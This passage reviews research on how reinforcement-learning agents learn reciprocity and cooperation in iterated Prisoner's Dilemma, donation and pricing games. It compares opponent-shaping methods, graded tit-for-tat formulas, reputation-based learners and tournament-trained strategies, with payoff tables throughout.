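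1. An agent that faced only random opponents learned to recognise an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to a good reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

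The last stage was less reliable with the standard actor-critic method, where some pairs later returned to mutual defection. Reaching cooperation this way also requires a window longer than one round, because a single outcome isn't enough to identify an opponent's strategy.

Cooperation between different shaping methods is less common. Lee and colleagues held a tournament with Axelrod's payoffs, in which mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round and mutual defection 1. LOLA had to estimate its partner's policy in this tournament, and Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct COALA-PG because no code was available. These are some of the average payoffs over 50 matches:

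| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and naive | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| DUOS and naive | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS and COALA-PG | 1.25 | 1.18 |

The M-FOS and COALA-PG agents had trained only against naive learners, so they had learned to exploit but never needed to reach an agreement with another shaping agent. Lee and colleagues also trained their version of COALA-PG in a mixed group, but it didn't learn to cooperate there. This casts some doubt on how easily others can reproduce the result of Meulemans and colleagues, although the problem may be in Lee and colleagues' version.

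DUOS cooperates well with copies of itself, but selfish learning doesn't fully explain this. Copies of DUOS played each other in 40% of the initial training, and Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of their payoffs. Exploiting a copy therefore brought no advantage in training. Against naive learners, DUOS received only its own payoff, and it learned to exploit them.

### Steering a learner with a fixed rule

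A player can also steer a selfish learner without changing its own strategy. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) compared three fixed strategies in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 2. Against a typical memory-one strategy, a selfish learner ended up always defecting. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it learned to cooperate fully, but learning could be slow and the fixed player's payoff could fall along the way. Against tit-for-tat, it learned quickly and both payoffs rose throughout, because tit-for-tat keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal.

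McAvoy and colleagues then trained an agent, which they call an enforcer, to find such a strategy by itself. Its objective is to make the two payoffs equal, whatever the opponent does. After each round, it adjusts its policy to compensate in the next round for any difference. In a long donation game, the error it has to reduce comes down to

(b + c) × |partner's last gift − own expected next gift|

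which is zero only if the enforcer copies its partner. In a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the enforcer learned a strategy very close to tit-for-tat after playing 100 random opponents in succession. This shows that a memory-one learner can discover reciprocity from experience, but the enforcer was pursuing equality and not its own payoff. A naive learner with the same opponents would have had no such objective.

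The enforcer also worked in a game with three levels of cooperation, which is closer to graded actions. Players could give nothing, give up 1 point so that their partner gains 3, or give up 2.5 points so that their partner gains 4. Two players who both choose the middle level earn 2 points each, compared with 1.5 if both give the maximum. The enforcer learned to keep payoffs nearly equal, which gives a selfish partner reason to settle on the middle level. McAvoy and colleagues also set the enforcer a generous target that no strategy can meet exactly in this game. It still learned a strategy against which a selfish partner does best at the middle level. However, a round with three levels has only nine possible outcomes, so the enforcer could encounter each of them many times during training.

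## Simulations with graded actions

Few experiments let learners choose how much to cooperate, and even fewer also vary how many rounds they remember. In most of them, the researchers either built reciprocity into the agents or trained a single learner with partners that never changed. One of the oldest comes closest to a direct test.

### Evolved networks with a three-round window

Harrald and Fogel (1996), in *Evolving continuous behaviors in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, evolved small neural networks that could choose any level between full defection and full cooperation. Each network received both players' last three moves. They set the payoffs by fitting a plane to Axelrod's four values. On this plane, moving from no cooperation to full cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1.5 points and raises the partner's by 3.5, so the break-even slope is about 0.43. The networks that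 scored best against the rest of the population survived, and random changes to their weights produced the next generation.

Populations of networks with two hidden units didn't sustain cooperation. With twenty, cooperation could emerge, but it usually remained incomplete and could collapse again. A single hidden unit is enough for a response that rises smoothly with the partner's last move, so the small networks probably didn't fail for lack of capacity. Extra units may instead have made cooperative rules easier to reach through small random changes. The memory window stayed at three rounds, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of memory and network size. It also relied on selection between networks, so it doesn't show what a single network would learn from its own rewards.

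### Tit-for-tat wrapped around learned skills

Reward-driven learners did no better in a simple test in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of policy-gradient learners that saw only the previous round of a two-action Prisoner's Dilemma. No pair learned mutual cooperation, even though every game started as if both players had just cooperated. They therefore programmed reciprocity into their agents instead of trying to get agents to discover it.

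The simulations used the Coin Game, a grid game in which Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA. An agent earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour also makes that agent lose 2 points. Leaving such a coin alone is like cooperating in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. No single move counts as cooperating or defecting, and an agent can cooperate partially by taking only some of the coins of the other agent's colour.

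The agents learned two skills through self-play. In one set of training runs, each agent maximised its own reward and learned to grab every coin. In the other, each maximised the sum of both rewards and learned to take only its own colour. A fixed rule then switched between the two policies during play:

1. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner will earn than if it had made the cooperative move.
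2. It adds up these gains over time.
3. When the total passes a threshold, it simulates the game to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than a set multiple of that total.
4. It plays selfishly for that many steps, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

In the main experiments the threshold was 1 point and the multiple was 4. The size of the offence therefore determines how long the punishment lasts, but the agent always punishes with the same selfish policy. The agent needs to store only two numbers, the running total and the number of punishment steps left. Its memory isn't a fixed window of past steps, because a small offence stays in the total until a punishment clears it.

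The threshold turned out to be essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their rule with a strict version of Grim, which switches to the selfish policy for good as soon as the partner makes any move other than the one it expects. These are some of the average scores from games of 1,000 rounds:

| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and cooperative | 69 | 69 |
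| Selfish and selfish | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | 63 | 63 |
| Tit-for-tat and cooperative | 69 | 66 |
| Tit-for-tat and selfish | −14 | 33 |
| Strict Grim and strict Grim | 2 | 2 |
| Strict Grim and cooperative | 109 | −56 |

Strict Grim treated even fully cooperative partners as defectors. Each agent had learned its own way of cooperating, so two cooperative agents often chose different moves in the same position. The same problem would arise with graded actions if a player punished every gift that differed even slightly from what it expected. Punishing only differences above a threshold avoids this, but Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a higher threshold lets a clever partner cheat more.

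A partner of the tit-for-tat agent earned 66 by cooperating and 33 by playing selfishly. In 20 further training runs, a selfish learner with this agent as its fixed partner learned to leave the other colour alone. Like the Q-learner facing tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate and did not need to learn to reciprocate.

### A formula for graded tit-for-tat

Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this switch with a formula for the level of cooperation. If the player last gave x and the partner last gave y, the player's next level is

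αx + (1 − α)[r + (1 − r)y]

The expression in square brackets is Verhoeff's damped tit-for-tat, with the damping r as the player's generosity. The inertia α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of its own last level the player keeps. Before each move, the player also updates its generosity:

r ← max(0, r + β(y − x)), plus r₀ with probability γ

The term β(y − x) makes the player more generous after the partner gave more than the player did, and less generous after the partner gave less. The last term, random forgiveness, occasionally restores the player's initial generosity, r₀.

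Le Gléau and colleagues tested α = 0.6, β = 0.6, γ = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.3. Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, their formula sets the first cooperation level to 0, so cooperation can start only through generosity. If two such players meet and neither triggers random forgiveness, both cooperate at a level of 0.12 in the next round. Their distance from full cooperation then shrinks by 12% a round, so their cooperation levels pass 0.9 after about 18 rounds.

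Adaptive generosity matters most against a partner who gives nothing. With β = 0, the player's level would rise to 0.3 and stay there, giving a defector 0.9 points a round in the donation game with b = 3. With β = 0.6, generosity falls to zero after a few rounds, and the defector receives about 0.7 units in total. Once r is zero, the formula becomes one of André and Day's adjustment rules, in which the player closes 40% of the gap to its partner each round. This rule has a long-run slope of 1.

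The formula includes random forgiveness because two players whose generosity has run out can't repair a shortfall. A constant defector can exploit this only slightly. Each time forgiveness restores the player's generosity from zero, the defector receives roughly another 0.7 units, which averages less than a tenth of a unit per round at γ = 0.1.

### What the agents in the grid world learned

The formula only outputs a level of cooperation, so the agents also need to know how to act on it. Le Gléau and colleagues designed a game in which four agents collect coins in separate rooms. An agent gains 2 points whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour, and the collector loses 1 point if the coin is another agent's colour. Through self-play, the agents learned a separate policy for every combination of agents they might help.

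These policies are all-or-nothing. To act on a level of 0.7, an agent periodically makes a random choice to help with probability 0.7. Although the formula is graded, the behaviour is closer to probabilistic play in a two-action game, and the partner has to infer the level from a series of moves.

In the circular version of the game, each agent can help only the next one, and the last can help only the first. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here because agents can't directly repay the one that helped them. Le Gléau and colleagues combined their formula with an algorithm that looks for cycles of agents through which help can return to the giver. This raised the four agents' combined reward from about 6 to 65 points per 100 steps.

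They then tested the terms of the formula separately. In the first three rows below, the simulation told the agents how cooperative the others were. In the last, the agents had to estimate this themselves. The figures are points per 100 steps in the version where pairs of agents can help each other directly:

| Formula | Combined reward of all agents | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting | What the agent gains over defecting when all others defect |
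|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia and fixed generosity | 66.7 | 2.1 | −6.6 |
| With adaptive generosity | 62.7 | 14.7 | 0.6 |
| With random forgiveness as well | 62.8 | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| The same, with estimated cooperation | 59.9 | −7.7 | −13.2 |

Adaptive generosity gave partners a much stronger reason to cooperate and removed most of the losses to defectors, as the calculation above suggests. Le Gléau and colleagues credit random forgiveness with recovering the small loss in combined reward. Combined reward did recover in the circular game, rising from 61.3 to 64.9, but not in this game. With only three runs for each setting, neither difference is reliable.

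The last row is more important for learning agents. An agent estimated how cooperative a move was by comparing the move's value under a helpful policy with its value under a selfish one. These estimates were so poor that a partner now earned more by defecting. Even a perfect response rule doesn't help if the agent can't tell how much its partner gave. This problem disappears in a game where players just choose a number, but then these agents have nothing to learn. The designers of both hybrids had already decided when the agents should help and when they should be selfish, so the agents learned only how to do each.

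### A donation game with reputations

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns from its own rewards when to cooperate. At each step of their game, one agent can give another any amount from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, the giver of a full gift loses 1 point and the recipient gains 10. The recipient then rates the giver between 0 and 1, and later partners can see these ratings. The learner uses one neural network to choose how much to give and another to choose what rating to send.

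The learner had two partners with fixed strategies. One never gave anything. The other gave more when the average of its own reputation and the recipient's was higher. For example, it gave 0.95 when both reputations were 0.8 and 0.05 when both were 0.2. Both partners rated a giver badly only for giving little to someone with a good reputation.

To do well, the learner had to give to the cooperative partner and refuse the defector. It also had to use its ratings to keep the cooperative partner's reputation high. The reference score for full cooperation between the learner and this partner is 2.25 points per interaction. In every four interactions, the learner has one chance to give to each partner and one chance to receive from each, so it loses 1 point and gains 10.

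Lin and colleagues compared their method with DPG, DDPG and TD3, three standard actor-critic methods for continuous actions. In these methods, a neural network called the critic estimates the value of each action. DDPG adds a store of past experience and slowly changing target networks to stabilise learning, and TD3 adds a second critic and updates the policy less often.

| Method | Points per interaction | Share of the reference | Runs in which both networks learned to respond |
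|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient, with access to the partners' true rules | 2.24 | 99% | 4 of 5 |
| Reciprocity gradient, with learned models of the partners | 2.225 | 99% | 20 of 20 |
| DPG | 1.81 | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 1.55 | 69% | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 1.54 | 69% | 0 of 10 |

Learners trained with the three standard methods gave nearly the same amount whatever the recipient's reputation, and sent nearly the same rating whatever the giver had done. Lin and colleagues report TD3's constant gift as near 0 in the main discussion but near 1 in an appendix. These agents fail the response test with either value. With the reciprocity gradient, the learner's giving rose sharply once the recipient's reputation was good enough, and its ratings followed an S-shaped curve from low for stingy partners to high for generous ones.

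### Why sampled rewards can miss the benefit of giving

Suppose that partners rate gifts honestly, that a reputation is the average of the last ten ratings, and that every partner gives an amount equal to the recipient's reputation. If the learner gives 0.1 more, it immediately loses 0.1 points. Its new rating rises by 0.1 and its reputation by 0.01, so the next partner gives 0.01 more, which earns the learner 0.1 points. If the learner receives ten gifts while that rating still counts, it gains 1 point in total, ten times its initial loss.

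The immediate loss is easy to learn, but the benefit comes in small amounts from partners who may not have been involved in the original exchange. A single gift can be worth anything from 0 to 10 points, depending on the giver. A critic that learns only from samples has to detect changes of 0.1 points among these much larger variations. Lin and colleagues argue that the policy settles on a constant output before the critic's estimates become useful.

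Their method calculates the benefit directly. The learner first plays some games and trains small networks to predict each partner's gifts and ratings from what everyone can observe. It then replays the same sequence of meetings in a simulation, with these models in place of the real partners. Every step in the simulation is differentiable, so the learner can compute how its total reward would change if it gave slightly more. In the example, a single later gift contributes

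10 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 point per extra unit given

where the factors are the value of a gift, the effect of giving on the rating, the effect of the rating on the reputation, and the effect of the reputation on the later gift. Adding up all later gifts gives 10 points per unit, compared with a cost of 1. The product of the last three factors, summed over later gifts, is a slope in the same sense as before, except that it can run through several partners. The method also includes longer chains, such as a rating that changes one partner's reputation and thereby how a second partner treats the first.

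This differs from opponent shaping, which differentiates through the partner's learning. Here the partners never learn, and the gradient runs only through their responses.

### How far the collapse generalises

Constant policies did well in one variation, where the cooperative partner's generosity depended only on its own reputation, so the learner's giving could not affect how much it received. The best policy was to praise this partner and give nothing, which could earn up to 2.5 points. DDPG and TD3 scored 2.39 and 2.37 with constant policies, slightly more than the reciprocity gradient's 2.34. Lin and colleagues attribute these scores to constant cooperation, but a player who always gave the maximum could earn at most 2 points here, so the learners must have been giving much less.

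In other settings, the standard methods settled on the wrong constant action. When both partners followed the forgiving rating rule, always giving the maximum was close to optimal. The reciprocity gradient earned 4.08 of a possible 4.5 points, while DPG, DDPG and TD3 earned between 1.48 and 1.63. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the runs were much shorter and Lin and colleagues repeated each only three times.

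The reciprocity gradient can collapse too. Stern Judging, a stricter rating rule, also penalises players for being generous to someone with a bad reputation. Under this rule, the learner learned to respond to reputations in only one of three runs when it fitted its models only to games played with its current policy. The policy soon produced mostly cooperative encounters, so there was little data for fitting the models to other kinds of encounter. Lin and colleagues then let the learner play 100 games with random gifts, fitted the models to those games and kept them fixed. They also added more noise and trained for longer. Seven of ten runs then succeeded, and the other three still ended in constant policies. An accurate gradient is therefore not enough if the learner has never seen how its partners respond to unusual behaviour.

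The size of the gap in the main experiment is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues gave the reciprocity gradient's rating network a learning rate 100 times that of its giving network, because the rating network's gradients were much smaller. They report only the lower rate for the standard methods, so some of the constant ratings may reflect slow learning. These methods' shorter training is a less likely explanation, because TD3 still reached only 70% of the reference when Lin and colleagues trained it for as many iterations as their own method.

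Repeated meetings between the same agents also mattered. In another test, each agent could give to each of the others only once per game. The reciprocity gradient's score fell from 98% to 80% of the reference, and its rating network became constant in all seven runs, though its giving network still responded to reputations in six of them. The gradient for the rating network was about five times smaller because a partner's improved reputation had fewer chances to benefit the learner within the game.

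Continuous actions make the calculation easier, but they aren't the cause of the difficulty. Lin and colleagues also applied their method to a two-action Prisoner's Dilemma, using a smooth approximation of the choice between actions during training. The learner again responded to reputations. Against two Stern Judging partners, it averaged 3.62 points a round by occasionally exploiting partners in good standing, compared with 3 points for mutual cooperation.

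### Fixed partners and the memory window

Lin and colleagues describe their method as a way to find the best reply to an established population. The learner's partners already rewarded good reputations, and the learner learned to benefit from this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reciprocity would develop between agents that all start without it. Lin and colleagues list an experiment in which every agent learns, but report no results from it.

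The simulations varied the memory of the learner's partners only in a simple setting where the partners rated gifts honestly and gave according to reputation. The learner earned 4.36 points when the partners looked at only the latest rating, 4.29 when they looked at three, and 4.26 when they used the entire history. This slight decline agrees with the earlier analysis of averaging, in which a longer window delays the return on a gift.

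The learner itself always had access to the full history. Lin and colleagues leave open what would happen if its own window were short.

### A reservoir that remembers by fading

Nakamura (2026), in *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games*, used a different kind of memory in a two-player game with graded actions. The payoffs interpolate between Axelrod's four values, as in Verhoeff's version. Each agent contains a reservoir, a network of 30 randomly connected units that receives both players' latest actions. The units' activity also depends on their previous activity, so traces of earlier rounds fade gradually. A simple formula converts the activity into a cooperation level.

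The agent's action is a weighted average:

action = w × reservoir's output + (1 − w) × partner's last action

The second part is graded tit-for-tat, which Nakamura programmed in advance. In the most successful version, the weight w is normally 0.85 but falls when the agent detects something unusual. It looks for changes in the reservoir's activity and output, and for disagreement between the reservoir and tit-for-tat. After a partner starts to defect, w drops to as little as 0.05 within five rounds, so the agent copies its partner almost exactly.

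The agent needs this adjustment to retaliate effectively. If the reservoir keeps producing 0.98 and the weight stays at 0.85, the agent's action is about 0.83 + 0.15y, where y is the partner's last action, so the slope is only 0.15. Near full cooperation, a unit of giving in this game costs 2 points and brings the other player 3, so the break-even slope is about 0.67. Until the agent reduced the weight, the partner would therefore gain by giving less. The agent ignores signals below a threshold, so small shortfalls may not trigger this reduction, and the partner may still gain by giving slightly less.

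Neither of the reservoir's two learning stages used rewards. Nakamura first exposed it to rounds in which both players fully cooperated and rounds in which both fully defected. Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear formulas, then set the output to about 0.95 for full cooperation and 0.05 for full defection. In the second stage, the connections between the units adapted to a partner that always cooperated. The connections changed according to Oja's rule, which strengthens those between units that are active together while limiting their growth.

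The agent thus learned to recognise cooperation from labelled examples and became accustomed to it through repetition. It never had to find out whether cooperating was beneficial. The examples also contained no rounds in which one player cooperates and the other defects, so the training, like that of the two Q-learners that shared a table, gave no direct evidence about how to respond to exploitation.

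Nakamura's main result is that the reservoir smooths out a partner's errors. When a cooperative partner defected at random in 10% of rounds, tit-for-tat copied every defection, while the variance of a 30-unit reservoir's output was about 250 times lower than tit-for-tat's. Larger reservoirs smoothed out isolated defections better. The variance was 23 times lower with 5 units and about 1,600 times lower with 75.

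But low variance alone isn't evidence of good reciprocity, because a constant policy has no variance. Nakamura also compared the reservoir with a version of tit-for-tat that copies a running average of the partner's actions. With a very slow average, this version reduced the variance 158-fold but took 200 rounds to recover after a period of defection, whereas the reservoir recovered almost immediately. The reservoir therefore has a practical advantage over simple averaging, though its quick recovery also reflects its training to return to cooperation.

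### Price competition with many levels

Economists have studied a related dilemma in simulated markets. Each of two sellers can usually gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep their prices high. A high price therefore counts as cooperation between the sellers, although their customers pay more. One seller's best price depends on what the other charges, which isn't true of the best move in the donation game, so the c/b threshold doesn't apply directly.

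In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs choose from 15 price levels. Each program remembered both prices from the last period, which gave 225 possible situations. Remembering two periods would give 50,625. The programs learned from their own profits and couldn't communicate, yet they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level.

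To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for one period. The other program responded by cutting its own price. Both then gradually returned to their earlier prices over the next several periods. The price war usually made the original cut unprofitable.

This pattern resembles graded reciprocity with forgiveness, and the programs learned it without a built-in rule. Punishment could last several periods even with a one-period memory, because each pair of low prices led to a slightly higher pair. Strict tit-for-tat would never undo the price cut, so the return to high prices requires a response that is more generous than copying or also depends on the program's own last price.

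Researchers disagree about whether such programs have learned to deter price cuts. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices in their simulations to imperfect exploration. On this view, the programs stop searching before they find that a lower price would be more profitable, so high prices alone aren't evidence of a strategy to deter price cuts. Calvano and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence, because the trained programs responded to a forced price cut. But it doesn't establish that the threat of punishment raised prices during learning.

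The programs' response could also be a form of win-stay lose-shift, as in Werner's simulated market, but the strategies are harder to tell apart with many prices than with two. After one large price cut, copying, win-stay lose-shift and a fixed punishment can all produce a low price in the next period. An experimenter could distinguish them by forcing cuts of different sizes and setting each program's own last price independently of the cut. A graded reciprocator would answer a small cut with a small one, while a program with a fixed punishment would respond the same way to small and large cuts.

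## Tests against defectors and other fixed opponents

A forced price cut tests how a program responds to a single deviation. A partner that never cooperates is a harder test because it never returns generosity. Most partners are less extreme, so researchers also test strategies against large collections of fixed opponents and in populations where successful strategies spread.

### What a defector can take

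Suppose that a player gives the average of the partner's last m gifts and starts from full trust, as if the partner had given 1 in every round before the game. Against a constant defector, the player gives 1, then (m − 1)/m, then (m − 2)/m, and so on down to nothing. The total number of units is

(m + 1)/2

Against a defector, tit-for-tat (m = 1) gives away 1 unit, and a player who averages over five rounds gives away 3. With b = 3, the defector gains 3 points from tit-for-tat and 9 from the averaging player.

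A partner can't get further ahead by mixing gifts with defections. Apart from the initial trust, the player only returns what the partner has already given, so no partner can ever receive more than (m + 1)/2 units beyond what it gave. The same limit holds on average in the two-action game if the player cooperates with probability equal to the partner's recent cooperation rate.

A rule with a generous floor has no such limit, because it loses the floor amount in every round, but it repairs mistakes. The table compares three rules over 100 rounds. The last column is for two players who use the same rule and cooperate fully until one slips once from 1 to 0.4.

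| Rule | Units given to a constant defector | Units of cooperation the pair loses after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 60 |
| Average of the last five rounds | 3 | About 20 |
| Generous: 0.25 + 0.75x | About 26 | 2.4 |

Which rule is best depends on how common defectors and mistakes are. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, players meet either their own kind or constant defectors, and every match between two cooperators begins with a mistake. A generous player then earns about 58 points more than a tit-for-tat player when each meets its own kind, and about 25 less against a defector. The generous player therefore earns more on average unless more than 70% of partners are defectors. If nobody makes mistakes, tit-for-tat earns at least as much as generosity with either kind of partner.

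These figures assume the player's rule is fixed. If the player is instead a naive learner, a shaping agent can take far more from it by first teaching it to cooperate.

### Strategies trained on a library of opponents

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies to score well against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies for the two-action game. They call their methods reinforcement learning, but the algorithms worked on complete strategies, and no strategy changed its rule during a match. In most cases, an evolutionary algorithm ran for 500 generations, each time keeping the 10 best of 40 candidates and varying them.

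They then held a tournament with 176 strategies, 200-round matches and Axelrod's payoffs, and repeated it 50,000 times. The trained strategies took the first eleven places. In a second tournament, each move had a 5% chance of being reversed. These are some of the results, with average points per round:

| Strategy | Rounds it uses | Without noise | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Opponent's first two, both players' last two | 1st, 2.96 | Below 15th |
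| 16-state machine | Up to 16 | 3rd, 2.95 | 10th, 2.38 |
| 16-state machine trained with noise | Up to 16 | 5th, 2.92 | 3rd, 2.52 |
| Memory-one rule with probabilities | Last round | 10th, 2.90 | Below 15th |
| Neural network trained with noise | Whole match | 11th, 2.86 | 2nd, 2.53 |
| DBS, designed by people to handle noise | Whole match | 12th, 2.86 | 1st, 2.57 |

Without noise, a longer memory helped little. The trained memory-one rule scored only 0.05 points a round less than the winner. With noise, the best strategies used many more past rounds, probably because a player needs a longer record to tell whether a move was an accident or part of the opponent's strategy.

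Tit-for-tat never won the standard tournament. The top strategies resembled it in never defecting first and in retaliating quickly, but the one-round rules that came out of training were different. When Harper and colleagues allowed only fixed responses to the last round, training produced Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. When they allowed probabilities, it produced this rule:

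| Last round | Trained memory-one rule cooperates | Tit-for-tat cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% |
| Only the opponent defected | 52% | 0% |
| Only the player defected | 0% | 100% |
| Both defected | 12% | 0% |

This rule reciprocates after its own cooperation (slope 0.48) but not after its own defection (slope −0.12). If it starts exploiting an unconditional cooperator, it never stops. It also keeps cooperating with a constant defector in about 20% of rounds. That weakness did it little harm here, since only one of the 176 entries was a plain constant defector.

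A strategy's rank in the tournaments also depends heavily on whether success is measured by wins or by score. The constant defector won about 162 of its 175 matches but was not among the 15 highest scorers, while the top-scoring lookup table won only 48. Harper and colleagues also trained some strategies to take over a population instead of to score well. Two of these developed a "handshake", an opening sequence that lets copies recognise each other. Each won more than 130 matches but also missed the top 15 by score.

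### A learned strategy close to tit-for-tat

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ordinary Q-learning produced something much closer to tit-for-tat. The study trained 49 Q-learners with a two-round memory alongside 49 "mentors" with fixed strategies. The mentors were seven copies each of tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and four more elaborate strategies, two of which eventually defect permanently against a partner who has defected. None always defected. In each training game, a learner played 20 rounds against a random mentor or another learner, and both players chose their first move at random.

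Each learner's reward for a round was 80% of that round's payoff, plus 20% of its average payoff in the game if it had scored at least as much as its opponent. Su and colleagues chose the training payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0.1 and S = 0 to make mutual defection unattractive.

The discount factor was only 0.5. At that value, ignoring the bonus, a learner that faced only tit-for-tat would earn the same by cooperating steadily as by defecting once and then returning to cooperation. The less forgiving mentors probably helped make steady cooperation the better choice.

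Su and colleagues call the resulting strategy memory-two bilateral reciprocity, or MTBR. It copies the opponent's last move, with two exceptions:

1. In the second round, it cooperates even if the opponent defected in the first, provided that it cooperated itself.
2. After two rounds of mutual defection in a row, it cooperates.

An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Dominant Strategies in Evolutionary Games*, lists MTBR's response to all 20 possible histories, including the shorter ones at the start of a game. MTBR matches tit-for-tat in 18 of them. This is good evidence that Q-learners can learn conditional cooperation when they play against a variety of reciprocators, as the argument about single opponents predicts.

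Wang and Wang (2025), in *AI4Games*, ran the training several times and screened the results for a strategy that was stable, simple and successful, so their result isn't evidence that learners usually find such a strategy. Su and colleagues report that MTBR appeared more often when learners met mentors more often, and still appeared in some runs when only a quarter of the games were with mentors.

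### Its scores against particular opponents

The full list of responses is enough to calculate how MTBR does against any fixed opponent. The next table gives long-run average scores per round under Axelrod's payoffs, with random first moves for all strategies except the constant defector. The extortioner is a memory-one strategy whose average score always exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by twice as much as its opponent's does.

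| Opponent | MTBR earns | Opponent earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extortioner | 1.80 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| MTBR | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

A constant defector does well against MTBR, which attempts to restore cooperation every third round indefinitely. In the donation game with b = 3, the defector averages 1 point a round, as much as it would against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3. MTBR therefore does badly on this test, even though it closely resembles tit-for-tat.

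The same persistence helps MTBR against the extortioner. Tit-for-tat and the extortioner end up defecting forever, but MTBR keeps restarting cooperation and earns 0.80 points more than tit-for-tat does, while the extortioner gains twice that amount.

MTBR earns more than tit-for-tat does with cooperative partners because the games begin with random moves. Two tit-for-tat players never recover from a bad start, while two MTBR players are always cooperating by the third round. If everyone opened by cooperating and made no errors, both pairs would earn 3 points a round.

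But MTBR forgives a lone defection only in the second round. If one of two MTBR players makes an error later in the game, they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would, until another error occurs. With very rare errors and very long games, two MTBR players average 2.75 points a round and two tit-for-tat players average 2.25. Two generous tit-for-tat players average close to 3, because they can forgive in any round.

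### How it spreads in a population

Su and colleagues let MTBR compete with the seven mentor strategies and eight zero-determinant strategies, including several extortioners. Players met for 20 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs and tended to copy others who earned more. Without MTBR, generous tit-for-tat became the most common strategy and the average payoff reached 2.90. With MTBR, the exploitative strategies declined first, then generous tit-for-tat, and finally Gradual, which answers each new defection with a longer punishment. MTBR took over the population, and the average payoff rose to 2.94. MTBR players earn this same amount with each other over 20 rounds, and they fall short of 3 only because of their random openings.

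MTBR also won in most variations:

| Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Players misplay 1% of moves | MTBR still far ahead |
| Players misplay 5% of moves | MTBR and generous tit-for-tat dominate together |
| 10% of updates pick a random strategy | MTBR holds about 77% |
| 1,000 rounds per game | MTBR takes over in about 90% of runs, generous tit-for-tat in the rest |

The result with 5% errors fits MTBR's limited forgiveness. Su and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of payoffs, no opponent can earn more against MTBR than it would from mutual cooperation. In the donation game, this limit holds for a constant defector if b is at least 1.5 times c.

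Neither set of strategies in these simulations contains a constant defector, which is the main gap. Su and colleagues count two unforgiving mentors as similar to a constant defector, but those mentors cooperate with any partner who cooperates. Su and colleagues acknowledge that most well-known strategies lose to constant defectors in direct encounters, but argue that average payoffs and resistance to invasion matter more.

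In 20-round games, a constant defector averages 2.40 points against MTBR, less than the 2.94 that MTBR players earn with each other, so a few defectors can't spread among MTBR players. But a few MTBR players have difficulty spreading among defectors, because they average 0.65 points against each defector, while defectors earn 1 point with one another. By this calculation, MTBR spreads only if it already makes up more than 39% of the population, compared with about 2% for tit-for-tat.

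In a population of defectors, tit-for-tat might therefore have to spread before more forgiving strategies can, as in the simulations by Geng and colleagues.

Only part of MTBR carries over to graded actions. A player can copy a gift of any size, but the second exception requires both players to have defected, so a graded version would have to define how small a gift counts as a defection. If only a gift of zero counted, two players who were both giving 0.3 would keep giving 0.3, as two graded tit-for-tat players would.

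### Two-round strategies that people wrote

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) also reports that two-round reciprocity dominates. Its results come from ten strategies that people wrote in advance, competing in a population of 100, and not from the simple Q-learning component it describes, so they don't show what a learner would discover. The subtitle refers to deep reinforcement learning combined with two evolutionary search methods, a genetic algorithm and CMA-ES. The experiments used neither deep learning nor these searches, which Li and colleagues list as future work.

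Li and colleagues use "bilateral reciprocity" for any two-round strategy that doesn't always make the same move. They tested three such strategies, not including MTBR. With errors in 2% of moves, these three together made up 61% of the population, four one-round strategies made up 26%, and three strategies that ignore history made up 14%. The most common was tit-for-two-tats, which overlooks isolated defections.

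None of the ten strategies was designed to exploit this tolerance by alternating between cooperation and defection. The second most common strategy defects forever once its partner has defected twice. As described, it has to count defections over the whole game, so it doesn't really fit in a two-round window.

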